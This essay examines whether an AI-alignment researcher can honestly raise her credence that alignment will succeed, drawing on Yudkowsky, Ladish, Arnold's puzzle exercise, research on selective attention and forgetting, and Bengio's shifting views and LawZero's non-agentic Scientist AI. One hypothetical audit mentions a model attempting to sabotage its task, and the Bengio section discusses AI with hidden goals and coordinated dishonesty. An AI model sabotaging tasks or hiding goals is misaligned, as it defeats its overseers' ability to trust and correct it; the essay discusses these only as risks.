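Yudkowsky describes a choice in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (December 2025), written for readers who had asked how he copes emotionally with what he regards as the approaching end of the world. He gave three methods and expected almost nobody to be able to copy them. First, as a fiction writer, he finds the character who goes mad in the face of doom a tiresome cliché and declines to be one. Second, he refuses to make the catastrophe a story about his own feelings. The third method is "a fiat decision to stay sane".

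He explains the third with the example of getting out of bed. When he can't get up, he sometimes looks inward at where his mind keeps its next movement, finds an image of himself staying in bed, and replaces it with an image of himself getting up. A few seconds later he gets up. The new image feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan because its job is to control his muscles. He thinks the human brain has reused some of its predictive machinery to send commands, so a command can feel like an expectation.

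If this is right, Yudkowsky can change the image without deceiving himself. A person who tries to get up by convincing herself that she certainly will, when she usually doesn't, has distorted her forecast. Yudkowsky says he leaves his forecast alone, following a rule he calls the "epistemic-instrumental firewall", which keeps factual questions completely separate from the consequences of believing one answer or another. He concedes that people who talk themselves into a self-fulfilling belief may find that it works, because the belief overwrites the same controlling image. He thinks they could get the same result without self-deception.

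He then extends the method from movements to reactions. He thinks that people who keep telling themselves it would be natural to break down under stress may be writing themselves an instruction to do so. He doesn't write himself that instruction, but he warns against summarising this as "I have decided not to expect to go insane", which would break the firewall.

One reader came close to this summary. Although he couldn't be certain that he would not go insane, he proposed entertaining thoughts and actions "under the expectation" that he wouldn't, because that was the most constructive way to face the situation. He was told that this broke the firewall and was "exactly as insane", and that "Beliefs are for being true. Use them for nothing else." That seems harsh, since he might have meant only that he would take his sanity for granted when making plans, as Bratman's builder takes the top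 estimate for granted. But "expectation" can mean either a belief or a planning assumption, and someone who had chosen the word for its benefits could slip from one meaning to the other without noticing.

Other readers raised more serious difficulties. One argued that planning and predicting can't always be kept apart, and gave the example of a person deciding whether to aim an essay at Alice or Bob. Her choice depends on whether she predicts that the essay will contain a certain idea. But she also decides whether to include the idea, based partly on whom she is writing for. She therefore has to keep switching between deciding whether to include it and predicting whether she will. The commenter thought that any intelligent planner might face this problem, not only humans with badly organised brains.

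The objection is a good one for plans that depend on one's own later choices. If the researcher is deciding whether to start an eighteen-month experiment, she has to estimate whether she will stick with it, and her resolve is part of the evidence. The objection is much weaker when applied to her credence that alignment will be solved, because the whole field's success is mostly not her decision. She can therefore plan her own part and forecast the outcome with little circularity. For the same reason, Yudkowsky's method can't raise her credence. She can load an image of herself opening the difficult experiment's files and her muscles can carry it out, but the field's solving alignment isn't an action she can perform.

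One reader recognised the technique from his own life and had used it to jump into a lake from a seven-metre cliff. He said that strong negative emotions can replace the technique's image with a more powerful one. He also found the technique hard to remember in the stressful moments when he needed it most, and its effect didn't last. Another reader tried to use it to get out of bed, failed to perform the inner steps, and got up anyway, though he didn't claim to know why. When a method consists of private mental acts, even the person performing them may be unable to tell whether they caused the result or whether a fresh resolution would have worked as well.

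Someone else objected that staying sane takes more than avoiding melodrama. They argued that a person who depends on leaving a mark on the world for a sense of meaning won't know what to do if the world is ending, and so needs a positive plan. The reply was "Base plan: Stay still, die quietly", on the grounds that this is already better than going crazy and that anyone who thinks of a better plan can switch to it. The reply is more serious than it sounds, because a person who no longer has to find the perfect response can start looking for a slightly better one, but it gives no reason to expect that a better one exists.

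Yudkowsky doesn't claim to have a remedy for suffering. Touching a hot stove hurts whatever you expect, and he thinks some distress may be just as independent of expectations. He said he would have a different answer for people who asked how to stop feeling terrible. His method might therefore help the researcher with the experiments she keeps putting off but do little about her dread.

### Planning for the worlds where the work matters

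She could leave her credence at 0.2 and use it better in choosing a project. Whatever she does, alignment will succeed in some possible futures and fail in many others. Her choice makes a difference only in the rest, so she should plan mainly for those, however unlikely they are.

Jeffrey Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, took a phrase for this from the card game Magic: The Gathering. An "out" is a draw that would still let a losing player win. Suppose a player has forty cards left in her deck and only two can save her, so her chance of drawing one next turn is 1 in 20. She should still arrange her position so that she can win if she draws one, because otherwise she loses whatever she does. She does this without persuading herself that she will draw one.

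Ladish was replying to an essay in which Yudkowsky had suggested that people motivate themselves by trying to help humanity "die with dignity", since survival seemed out of reach. Ladish wanted to keep Yudkowsky's honesty about the odds but found the talk of dying depressing. He also warned readers against relying on "comfortable improbabilities", unlikely events that they assume mainly because their plans would be hopeless otherwise.

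Several commenters thought the comparison with card games was dangerous because people working on AI can't list their outs, the ways they could still win, as a Magic player often can. They will tend to play for the few outs they have thought of while ruining others they haven't noticed. One commenter recommended imagining somebody screaming "YOU DO NOT KNOW ALL YOUR OUTS" until it sank in. Another pointed out that if one of a player's outs is that the next few turns go less badly than she fears, she should usually just play well.

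To use invented numbers, suppose the researcher thinks there is a 0.3 chance that AI companies will let outside testers see their training records. She could build a tool for searching those records, which would do 10 units of good if the companies opened them and none if they didn't, for an average of 3 units. Improving her current audits would do 2 units of good either way. The search tool is the better choice, even though it will probably do no good.

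Suppose she has a third option, to abandon the audits and rebuild all her team's work around the records. This would do 14 units of good if the companies opened them, but 8 units of harm if they didn't, because dangerous models would go unchecked. If she reasons only from the assumption that the companies will open them, rebuilding looks best, at 14 units against 10. But on average it would do 1.4 units of harm (0.3 × 14 − 0.7 × 8 = −1.4). She can safely rely on the assumption when designing the search tool, but she has to use the 0.3 probability when choosing between projects.

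The danger grows when a plan depends on several assumptions. Perhaps her tool will help only if the companies open their records, if the records contain signs of a model's bad intentions, and if the companies delay a release when a tester finds such signs. She gives each a 0.5 chance, and none sounds far-fetched. If they are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125. A 0.125 chance of ten units of good is worth 1.25 units on average, so she should have stayed with her audits.

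She can easily miss this while following the plan. She thinks about the second assumption as though the first were settled, and by the third she is making detailed plans for a world she has little reason to expect. One of Ladish's commenters recalled Yudkowsky saying that people can make such an assumption about once without it being a bad idea. The commenter thought that after a couple of times, they are living in a fantasy world.

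"About once" is too simple a rule. If the assumptions tend to be true together, perhaps because a cautious government would bring about all of them, the plan may fit far more than one world in eight. Some long chains of assumptions are also unavoidable. Ladish expected that any successful plan would need several things to go right, and saw nothing wrong with working on one of them while doubting that the others would happen. If alignment can't succeed unless all three of the researcher's conditions hold, she loses nothing by ignoring the other seven worlds, because no project would have saved anyone there. But if only her preferred project needs those conditions, she loses the chance to help in worlds where a different project could work.

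A person who puts the chance of success at 0.2 can take some encouragement from this. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay said that he would make peace with a fixed 99% chance of death, but could work hard against bad odds if he believed that the right decisions could shift them. He needed confidence that effort could change the outcome, which a person can have while thinking success unlikely. A researcher who thinks good work could raise the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.25 has more reason to work than one who puts it at 0.95 but thinks she can't affect it.

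### Nine predictions about a puzzle

All this assumes that she can plan around a claim for years and still judge its probability as she did at the start. Raymond Arnold (2024), in *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"*, reports an informal exercise in which people apparently failed to do so within a single session. He was testing a planning workshop with the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, in which players change the rules of each level by pushing words around the board. Players normally learn by trying things out, but Arnold asked participants to write a complete plan before making any moves, give a probability for each step, and try to solve the level on the first attempt. They had to guess how any part of the level they didn't understand worked.

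Three fairly young alignment researchers did the exercise, each alone with Arnold. Two were new to the game and finished the first couple of levels without much difficulty, then reached a harder one. The third had played before and started near where he had left off. All three studied their level for a while and said it looked basically impossible unless some questionable assumption was true. Although they hadn't really believed the assumption, they then gave it a probability of about 70%.

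Each carried out the plan, and it failed because the assumption was false. Each then made another assumption because the level seemed unsolvable without it, and again gave it about a 70% chance of being true, though they wouldn't normally have thought it likely. That failed too, as did a third attempt, so all nine of the three participants' predictions were wrong. By then the third participant had come down slightly, to 60% for one of his guesses.

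If the stated probabilities had been right and the attempts independent, eight predictions would each have had a 0.3 chance of failing, and the ninth a 0.4 chance. The chance of nine failures would then have been 0.3⁸ × 0.4, or about 3 in 100,000. Independence is a strong assumption, since someone who has misunderstood a level may fail three times because of one mistake. If each participant's three attempts had been bound to succeed or fail together, there would have been only three independent trials, and the chance of failure in all of them would have been about 1 in 37, or a little higher because one prediction was 60%. Even so, 70% was very probably too high. The right figure is much harder to determine, because even with independent attempts, a true success rate of 28% would produce nine straight failures about one time in twenty.

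Arnold was most struck by the participants' reasoning. They said aloud that the level was impossible without the assumption, often added that they wouldn't ordinarily think the assumption likely, and then treated it as probable. He describes this as slipping sideways into a more convenient world. If he is right, they first accepted a premise because they needed one, and within minutes they thought it more likely to be true for the same reason.

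The participants have a better case than Arnold makes for them. Puzzle designers ensure that their puzzles have solutions, so if the only route a player can find requires a certain assumption, this is some evidence that the assumption is true. This evidence is weaker the more often she overlooks the real solution. Suppose she first gave the assumption a 0.2 chance, and would certainly see no other route if it were true. By Bayes' theorem, her estimate should then rise to 0.7 only if she overlooks the real solution about one time in nine when the assumption is false. In a game full of counterintuitive levels, a beginner probably overlooks it far more often. If she does so eight times in ten, her estimate should rise only to 0.24.

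The same reasoning is weaker when applied to alignment, because nobody has guaranteed that the problem has a solution, let alone that people will find it in time. "If this assumption is false, we are doomed" doesn't count in favour of the assumption unless there is an independent reason to think we are not doomed.

Ordinary overconfidence could also explain the nine failures. People often give high probabilities to plans that fail, even when their hope doesn't depend on those plans. Arnold's girlfriend ran a similar exercise with another group of young, clever people, who said things like "I'm 90% sure this is going to work" and were also wrong, though Arnold gives no count for that group. He also had no control group of people who judged the same assumptions but didn't need them to be true in order to finish the level. If such onlookers had said 20% while the players said 70%, that would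 be good evidence that need had raised the players' estimates. If both groups had said 70%, the players might only have misunderstood the game.

Arnold later ran the exercise with a mix of younger and more experienced people in AI safety, several of them inclined to pessimism, and thought they did better overall. One produced a correct plan on the first try. Another got it wrong but had given a suitably low estimate of the chance of success. A third, whom he calls Bob, made three attempts and gave himself about a 50% chance each time. Bob had expected surprises but still went wrong in ways he hadn't imagined. He was shaken, no longer sure he believed in long-term planning, and alarmed by how confidently people around him talked about events several steps ahead.

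Bob's numbers may still have been reasonable. Someone whose 50% estimates were perfectly accurate would fail three times in a row one time in eight. The group's better results are also hard to interpret, because its members differed from the first three in both experience and temperament, and Arnold describes the results of only a few of them. Pessimists may be better at keeping their assumptions separate from their credences, or they may just give lower numbers, which would be more accurate in a game that most people lose.

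Arnold points out that puzzles are, on average, more deliberately counterintuitive than reality, but also clearer than real research, and that they show at once whether a plan has worked. An alignment researcher may not find out for years, if ever, whether a founding assumption was true. Arnold didn't know whether his first three participants had ever practised making calibrated estimates. A couple of hours with a training game had made him good at that game but not much better at predicting things he cared about.

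He is more hopeful about researchers who list their foundational assumptions and ask what they would do if the most important ones were false. Such a researcher could also write down her probability for an assumption before she knows whether any plan of hers will need it, and ask a colleague with no stake in the project for a second estimate. If, a year later, her figure had risen from 0.3 to 0.7 while the colleague's had stayed at 0.3, and neither had seen new evidence, she would have good reason to think she had started to believe her working assumption.

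## The view that optimism can be cultivated through attention and framing

The players in Arnold's puzzle exercise came to think their assumptions were likely without meaning to. Someone who wanted a higher credence might try to make that change on purpose. The best-known instructions for doing so are in the French mathematician Blaise Pascal's *Pensées*, published posthumously in 1670. Pascal argued that a prudent person should bet on God's existence, because belief requires little sacrifice and may bring an infinite reward. He then imagined a listener who accepts the argument but still can't believe.

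Pascal tells this man to stop collecting proofs, because his passions are holding him back, not his reason. He advises him to copy people who once had the same trouble and began by acting as if they believed, taking holy water and having masses said. Pascal promises that this will make him believe and will dull his mind (the French verb, *abêtir*, means to make someone like a beast). The man replies that this is what he fears, and Pascal asks what he has to lose.

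Involuntarists can accept that this might work, since the man decides only to go to mass, and faith comes later if it comes at all. But going to mass could change his beliefs in several ways. A person who goes every week hears sermons and stops hearing atheists, makes friends among believers, and gets used to saying that God exists. The researcher could try a secular version by attending the hopeful seminars, planning a conference ten years ahead and saying "when we've solved this". New friends and assigned roles can separately change what people expect. On her own, she can change which evidence she attends to and how she describes it.

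Locke and Kant both denied that people can control their beliefs directly, but they allowed this indirect kind of control. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Locke thought people can direct their attention, gather evidence and decide whether to reflect. This left one of his arguments for religious toleration open to objection, since he had argued that rulers' threats are useless because nobody can believe on command. Jonas Proast, an Oxford clergyman, answered in 1690 that threats could still work indirectly, by making people consider arguments they would otherwise ignore.

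Kant held that the will affects conviction only through the search for reasons, since a person freely "seeks out those grounds that could in any way bring about approval". This describes both a judge who looks for everything relevant to a case and a lawyer who looks only for what helps her client, as both control what they examine. The researcher who wants to reach 0.6 would have to search selectively, like the lawyer, and then be convinced as if she had looked for all the relevant evidence.

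### Ten findings

Suppose the researcher's credence that alignment will succeed is 0.2, and ten new findings about alignment come out in a month, five good and five bad. A good finding is twice as likely if alignment will succeed as if it will fail, so it doubles the odds of success, and a bad one halves them.

If she reads all ten findings, the doublings and halvings cancel out, so her odds stay at 1:4 and her credence at 0.2. If she reads the five good findings and only two of the bad ones, five doublings and two halvings multiply her odds by eight, from 1:4 to 2:1. Her credence rises to about 0.67, which is more than she wanted. She chose to leave three findings unread, but she drew the right conclusion from the seven she read and never had to believe something just by deciding to.

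But she also knows that she left three files closed. If she knows that all three were bad, she has to halve her odds three more times, which takes them from 2:1 back to 1:4. Her credence is 0.2 again, as if she had read everything. So the method works only while she ignores or forgets how she chose which files to read.

She might not know exactly what she skipped. Perhaps she judged the files by their titles, which correctly indicate whether a finding is good or bad four times in five. A finding whose title looks bad should then multiply her odds by two-thirds instead of a half. Three of them take her odds from 2:1 to 16:27, a credence of 0.37. That is an honest estimate, and it is higher than 0.2 because she lacks some information that would have lowered it. Her credence stayed this much higher only because the titles happened to be right each time, and if one of the closed files had contained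 good news, she would have missed that too.

She can't expect her credence to rise on average. At a credence of 0.2, she should think that the next finding has a 0.4 chance of being good. If it is good, her odds go from 1:4 to 1:2 and her credence rises to 0.33. If it is bad, they go to 1:8 and her credence falls to 0.11. Weighted by their chances, the two credences average 0.4 × 0.33 + 0.6 × 0.11, which is 0.2 again. The same holds for any evidence she weighs correctly. She can hope that next month's reading will make her more optimistic, but if she could predict that it would, she should be more optimistic already. A reading plan that she can count on to raise her credence must therefore leave something out of account.

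Advice to read hopeful work can still be good. Suppose a colleague, who also began the month at 0.2, gets his news from a forum that passes on every alarming result. He has seen the five bad findings but only two of the good ones, hasn't considered what the forum leaves out, and is down to 0.03. If he read the other three on a friend's advice, he would return to 0.2, where a full reading would have left him. Unlike the researcher, who is considering filtering the evidence, the colleague would become more optimistic because he had removed a filter.

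### Hiding news from one's later self

In 2002, the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole modeled how people might fool themselves when they know they are inclined to. They treated one person as a series of selves. Today's self learns something discouraging and knows that tomorrow's self tends to put off hard work. If tomorrow's self remembers the bad news, she may give up on a project that today's self still thinks is worthwhile, so today's self has a reason to make her forget it. The researcher who loses her afternoons to dread has the same reason to forget discouraging news.

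Suppose her team gets one important audit result a month, half of the results are bad, and she manages to forget half of the bad ones. Over 100 months she will have 50 good results, 25 bad ones that she remembers and 25 bad ones that she has forgotten. She will remember no bad result from 75 of those months, but only 50 of the 75 were free of bad news. If she knows how her memory works, she should be two-thirds confident, rather than certain, that such a month went well.

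Let *q* be the probability that no bad news came, and *λ* the probability that she remembers bad news when it does come. If she remembers none, the probability that none came is *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *λ*)). If *q* and *λ* are both 0.5, this is 0.5/0.75, or two-thirds.

When she forgets a bad month, she is two-thirds confident that it went well instead of knowing that it didn't. But after every good month, she is only two-thirds confident too. Her confidence is two-thirds in 75 of the 100 months and zero in the other 25, so it averages 0.5, which is the true share of good results. A person who fully allows for her own forgetting can therefore raise her confidence in some months only by lowering it in others. Bénabou and Tirole also considered people who underestimate how much they forget, and these people can become too optimistic on average.

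If the researcher reads all ten findings but a month later remembers only the five good ones and two of the bad, she will again arrive at 0.67 unless she allows for the gaps in her memory. She can't forget the other three at will, but she can pin the good findings above her desk and retell them at lunch, and people remember best what they go over most often. Even if she does this only because good news is pleasant to think about, she may come to overestimate how good the month was.

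### Choosing which question to answer

Framing changes how a person approaches the evidence without changing the evidence itself, for example by changing which question they consider. The researcher might give a credence of 0.8 that today's models are well behaved, but only 0.2 that systems far more capable than people will be. Both credences could be accurate because, as Leike warned, success with today's models may not carry over. If she spends her days on the question about today's models, she may start to answer 0.8 when asked about the more capable systems too. Her credence about alignment will then have risen although she has learned nothing that supports the rise.

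A pessimist can make the opposite substitution. He may think so much about superintelligence that he dismisses an audit result because it concerns a present-day model, even though such results are most of the evidence anyone has.

She could also choose what to compare alignment with. Air travel is an encouraging comparison because engineers made it very safe, but they did so partly by studying crashes, and alignment researchers have to succeed before the first catastrophe. Computer security is less encouraging, because attackers still find holes in important systems after decades of work. No rule determines which comparison is right, so she has some freedom to choose. Suppose three comparisons that she finds about equally apt suggest chances of success of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.05, which average 0.3. If she considers only the first, she has filtered her comparisons just as she might have filtered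 her reading. She could guard against this by listing the comparisons before working out what each implies.

Other framings change only how a fact feels. A 0.2 chance of success is also a 0.8 chance of failure, and some people will find "one chance in five" easier to live with than "four chances in five that we fail". In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 people. When the safe programme was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble. When the same outcome was described as 400 people dying, 22% did.

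The researcher can find out which kind of change she has made by writing down a forecast before and after adopting the new wording. If she feels better but still writes 0.2, her feeling has changed but her credence has not. This might be all she needs, because her trouble was dread, not the number. If she writes 0.4, the new wording has raised her credence as if it were evidence.

A true sentence can both calm a reader and mislead her. Suppose an audit records three attempts at sabotage in 1,000 runs. "The model tried to sabotage its task" and "the testers caught three attempts" are both true. The second may calm her by reminding her that people are watching, but it may also lead her to assume that there were only three attempts. The audit can't establish that, because it doesn't count any attempts the testers missed.

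### Investors who don't look

The arithmetic shows how selective attention would change a person's credence, but not whether people attend selectively. Economists have studied this among investors, who can check the value of their savings online at any time. In *The ostrich effect*, Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009) proposed that people look less when they suspect bad news.

In the model, an investor can't avoid hearing how the stock market has done, but she can choose whether to look up her own account now or later. Her account may have done better or worse than the market. Looking now gives her definite knowledge, which affects her feelings 1 + *α* times as strongly as suspicion. It also makes her get used to her new wealth at once, whereas if she waits, she has a fraction *θ* of the change left to feel later. In the simplest version, where she doesn't mind risk, looking changes her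 total satisfaction by (*α* − *θ*) times the market news.

Suppose *α* is 0.5, *θ* is 0.2 and the market has fallen by 10. If an investor looks, she feels a loss of 15 now and none later. If she doesn't, she feels a loss of 10 now and 2 later, which is 3 less in total. When the market has risen by 10, she gains 3 by looking. If *θ* were larger than *α*, she would look after a fall and not after a rise, so only data could show how investors behave.

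The first set of data came from Sweden's state pension system, which let people choose how to invest part of their pension. Between January 2002 and October 2004, an average of 10,903 people logged in each day, most of them without changing anything. After allowing for the day of the week, the number of trades and other factors, the economists found that when the market was 1% higher relative to its average for the previous four days, 120 to 140 more people logged in, just over 1% of the usual number. The second set came from Vanguard, an American investment company with about 21 million investors. In that data, a 1% rise went with 18,000 to 23,000 extra logins, on a daily average of about 417,000.

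The Swedish data count against the explanation that people logged in to trade rather than to enjoy good news. The correlation between logging in and the market was 0.35 with trading held constant, while the correlation between trading and the market was only 0.04 with logging in held constant. The economists also considered whether newspapers report more on rising markets, but knew of no evidence for this.

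Later work complicated the result. *Financial Attention* (Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2016) tracked investors' logins through 2007 and 2008 and found 9.5% fewer after the market declined. But according to Carnegie Mellon University's account of the research, investors did log in after extreme falls, presumably out of curiosity or to find something to buy. Investors who held only bonds looked more when the stock market was down. Gherzi, Stewart and colleagues (2014) found that individual investors who were active online checked their portfolios more often after both rises and falls, and compared them to meerkats, which keep watch for danger. So avoidance is common but not universal, and it seems to weaken when people are very alarmed or think they can do something about the news.

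These studies are also of limited use to the researcher because the investor in the model doesn't become more optimistic by not checking her account. She knows how the market did and correctly estimates her balance from that, so she avoids only the pain of knowing for certain. If an AI company announces an incident, a researcher who leaves the technical report unread may have a better evening, but a sensible person would already have lowered her credence that alignment will succeed when she heard the announcement. To end up more hopeful, she would also have to forget that she had a reason to avoid the report.

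### Forgetting, misperceiving and updating

Unwelcome news seems to lose its effect on people's beliefs over time. *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (Zimmermann, 2020) reports an experiment in which participants took an intelligence test and estimated how well they had done within a group of ten. They then learned how they had ranked against three other members of the group. Some gave a new estimate straight away and others a month later. Good and bad feedback both changed estimates at first, but after a month the effect of the bad feedback had faded while the good feedback still affected estimates. Participants also recalled the two kinds of feedback unequally. Paying them to be accurate reduced the bias.

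This is closer to what the researcher wants, because the participants ended up with higher opinions of themselves, not just fewer unpleasant moments. But they didn't follow a method. Zimmermann compared groups he had assigned to different delays, and the experiment gives no reason to think that a participant who tried to forget her score would have done better than the rest. The effect of payment also matters, because a researcher whose forecasts somebody will check next month has a reason to remember the bad results, but most people who hold views about alignment will never face such a check.

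Engelmann and colleagues (2024) tested whether fear itself makes people believe comforting things. They briefly showed participants patterns, such as tilted stripes, and paid them for correctly identifying what they had seen. Participants knew that one kind of pattern might bring a mild electric shock. Their answers did not affect whether the shock came, but participants were still less accurate when the pattern was the threatening one. The researchers found the same bias when the threat was a loss of money, but not when they replaced the losses with possible gains.

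The bias was stronger when the patterns were hard to make out. Paying more for correct answers reduced the bias only in a version where people could reduce the uncertainty by trying harder. Evidence about alignment is also hard to read, and extra effort doesn't always make it clearer. But glancing at stripes is very different from forming a judgement over years, and the participants didn't choose their errors. If fear affects the researcher in this way, it presumably has all along, and her 0.2 may already be too high.

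A better-known line of research holds that people take in good news more readily than bad. In a study published in 2011, the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and two colleagues asked 19 people to estimate their chances of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, such as Alzheimer's disease or robbery. After each estimate, participants saw how often the misfortune happens to people like them. Later they estimated their chances again. They moved further towards the statistic when it was lower than their first estimate than when it was higher.

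Punit Shah and colleagues objected in 2016 that rational people could produce this pattern. One reason is that the statistic gives the average person's risk, while participants estimate their own. Suppose a woman believes that 30% of people get a certain disease, and puts her own risk at half that, or 15%, because nobody in her family has had it. She then learns that the true average is 20%. This is good news, and she should lower her own estimate to 10%. But 20% is higher than her first estimate of 15%, so the experimenters would class it as bad news and record that she failed to take it in.

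People who think they are at higher risk than average can produce the opposite mistake, and the two mistakes may not cancel out. Shah and his colleagues showed with simulations that unbiased reasoners can look optimistic in this test. They also ran five experiments and found no evidence of optimistic updating. Sharot and her colleague Neil Garrett replied in 2017 that the bias remains after correcting for these problems. Given this dispute, it would be unwise to tell the researcher that she will favour good news if she just sees enough of both good and bad news.

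The evidence that people avoid and forget bad news is stronger than the evidence that they weigh it wrongly when they consider it. None of these studies asked participants to deliberately raise a particular credence and measured how many succeeded. Nobody has shown that such attempts succeed often enough to count as long-range control.

### Yoshua Bengio's changes of mind

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his part in developing modern AI, has described how attention affected his own views. In 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, in which Stuart Russell warns that people could lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. Bengio wrote in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023) that he had understood the argument intellectually but not taken in what it meant for him and his career.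 He kept feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophe.

He also reasoned that AI as capable as people was decades or centuries away, that society would benefit long before then, and that nobody could design safety measures for systems nobody could yet describe. Many of his colleagues agreed. When ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, its command of language had impressed him, and he came to expect human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

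After that he found the thoughts hard to get rid of. He wrote that it was horrible even to entertain them and that on some days he wished he could "just brush them away". He strongly wanted a more comfortable view, knew all the arguments for it, and had held it only months earlier, but he couldn't go back to it by wishing.

Bengio also looked for reassurance. In April 2026 he told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that for a while he had hoped somebody would have an answer that would calm him. He sought out people who thought everything would be fine and talked to them at length, but they didn't convince him. Pascal would have told him to keep spending time with them and argue less, but Bengio had gone to examine their arguments, and examining arguments doesn't guarantee being persuaded by them.

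When Wiblin asked why he had paid so little attention before, Bengio said that people want to feel good about their work. "It's not money," he added. He confirmed that he thought this explained his own case. He thought that reason alone is usually too weak to overcome such a feeling and that a person needs a second emotion to counter it. For him, this was love of his children and his grandchild, who was one year old at the time. Love made him look at evidence he had been avoiding, although it was not itself evidence about whether AI could be controlled. Emotions can therefore lead people to examine evidence as well as to avoid it.

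By January 2026 Bengio's outlook had changed again. Goldman (2026) reported in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, published in Fortune, that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. Three years earlier he had felt desperate, with no idea how anyone could fix the problem. Now he was very confident that people could build AI systems without hidden goals, and he credited his work at LawZero, a nonprofit he had launched in June 2025. LawZero is developing what he calls Scientist AI, a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no aims of its own. In April he told Wiblin that the change came mostly from about eight months of mathematical work turning his intuitions into precise conditions for safety.

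Bengio's optimism is narrower than the headline suggests. He thinks he has found a way to stop AI from doing harm on its own, and that researchers can probably build it in a reasonable number of years. But he doesn't think this settles the future. Because he now sees a way to avoid losing control of AI, he considers it more likely that a small group of people will use AI to set up a worldwide dictatorship. Wiblin recalled that in 2023 Bengio had put the chance of doom at 20%, and asked whether the figure had gone up or down. Bengio preferred not to give a figure because he knew of no scientific way to calculate it, so it is unclear how much his estimate has changed.

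### What an observer can infer about motive

In the Fortune interview, Bengio said that competition pushes people at OpenAI and Anthropic to see themselves as doing work that is good for the world. "Psychologists call it motivated cognition," he said, meaning that people won't let themselves think things that would threaten their idea of who they are. He said he had seen his own research the same way until he thought about his children's future. He told Wiblin that the wish to feel good about one's work biases everyone, "including me".

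A critic could argue that if wanting to feel good about his work led Bengio to dismiss the risks in 2019, it could lead him to overrate his own solution now. He founded LawZero, leads its research and asks governments and donors for money to expand it. In an October 2026 open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he wrote that he had "never been more confident" that people are on a path to AI that stays under human control. He also reported that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to the work, and he invited readers to join organisations like his.

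A motive to believe in a plan could produce a person's confidence in it, but a critic can't conclude that it did. Suppose an inventor who has worked on a plan for two years has a 90% chance of expressing confidence in it if it is sound, and a 60% chance if it isn't. His confidence then multiplies the odds that the plan is sound by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If an outside reviewer has an 80% chance of expressing confidence in a sound plan and a 10% chance in an unsound one, her confidence multiplies the odds by eight. These numbers are invented, but a motive generally makes a person's confidence weaker evidence that he is right, without making it evidence that he is wrong.

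Wiblin disliked such explanations for another reason. He admitted he often felt that people who dismiss the risks are deceiving themselves. But critics of him and Bengio said the two had read too much science fiction or needed to believe that safety work is important, and he found this neither credible nor persuasive. He had also noticed that many people with no money at stake aren't worried about AI. Bengio agreed that people have to answer each argument, and that he and Wiblin might be wrong.

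Whether wishful thinking is a plausible explanation for a change of view depends partly on the direction of the change. In 2023 Bengio came to a conclusion that cast doubt on the value of his life's work, so he had strong reason to resist it. Wishful thinking explains that change poorly, though the change did give him a new mission. In 2025 and 2026 his view moved in the direction he would have wished, which either wishful thinking or a good mathematical result could explain. The timing doesn't help to decide between them, because he was doing the mathematics and becoming invested in it during the same months.

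His account of his own motives also deserves some caution. It has become starker over time. In 2023 he wrote of somehow looking the other way, and gave several reasons for his earlier view that were respectable at the time. In the letter of October 2026 he wrote that he had fallen into motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe". He may understand himself better now, but he was also writing to persuade people to leave their jobs, and a confession of past self-deception suits that purpose. People can't directly observe what causes their beliefs, so someone who finds that a view he held for years was mistaken may conclude that he was avoiding the truth, when he was partly just wrong along with most of his field.

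Other people can do better by examining Bengio's plan. His team published its mathematical argument in July 2026. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the system could cause serious harm only by being dishonest in a coordinated way across many answers, and its training does not push it toward such dishonesty. The announcement says this holds under stated conditions, so mathematicians can check the argument and engineers can ask whether a real system would meet the conditions, without either group knowing why Bengio finds the argument convincing.

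Readers had begun to raise objections before the paper appeared. One commenter on *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80000_Hours, 2026), an online summary of the interview, doubted that a system trained only to predict could compete with systems trained to act. Another expected most people to skip the safety questions and ask the new AI how to build a superintelligence. Neither mentioned Bengio's motives. If they are right, his plan could be mathematically sound and still not lead to alignment in time.

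LawZero also plans to train small models with its own method and compare them with ordinary models of the same size, to see whether its models are more honest and equally capable. Bengio's response to the results could reveal something about his motives. If the experiments failed and he became less confident, he would be treating his optimism as an estimate. If they failed repeatedly and he stayed just as confident, without being able to explain why the failures didn't count, observers would have more reason to suspect that he was ignoring unwelcome evidence again.

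## How employers, colleagues and assigned roles shift expectations

Bengio sought out hopeful people, examined their arguments and remained unconvinced. Taking a job among them might have changed his mind, because he would have taken on their tasks and come to depend on their success. The researcher at 0.2 can choose where to apply for work and whom to eat lunch with. If some jobs reliably made people more hopeful, she could choose optimism about alignment by taking one of them.

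Staff at an AI company may be hopeful about alignment because hopeful people were more likely to apply, rather than because the company made them hopeful. To measure how a role affects people's expectations, researchers have to assign roles at random, as economists and psychologists have done with debaters and with participants playing lawyers.

### Sides drawn by lot

At international debating tournaments, the organisers announce a motion, assign sides at random and give the debaters 15 minutes to prepare. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters at four tournaments, just before and just after each debate. They asked how likely certain claims were to be true and offered prizes for accuracy. For the motion that the house regrets freedom of movement in the European Union, for example, debaters estimated the chance that more than 35% of British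 respondents in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in Europe's passport-free zone. If true, this would have helped the side supporting the motion.

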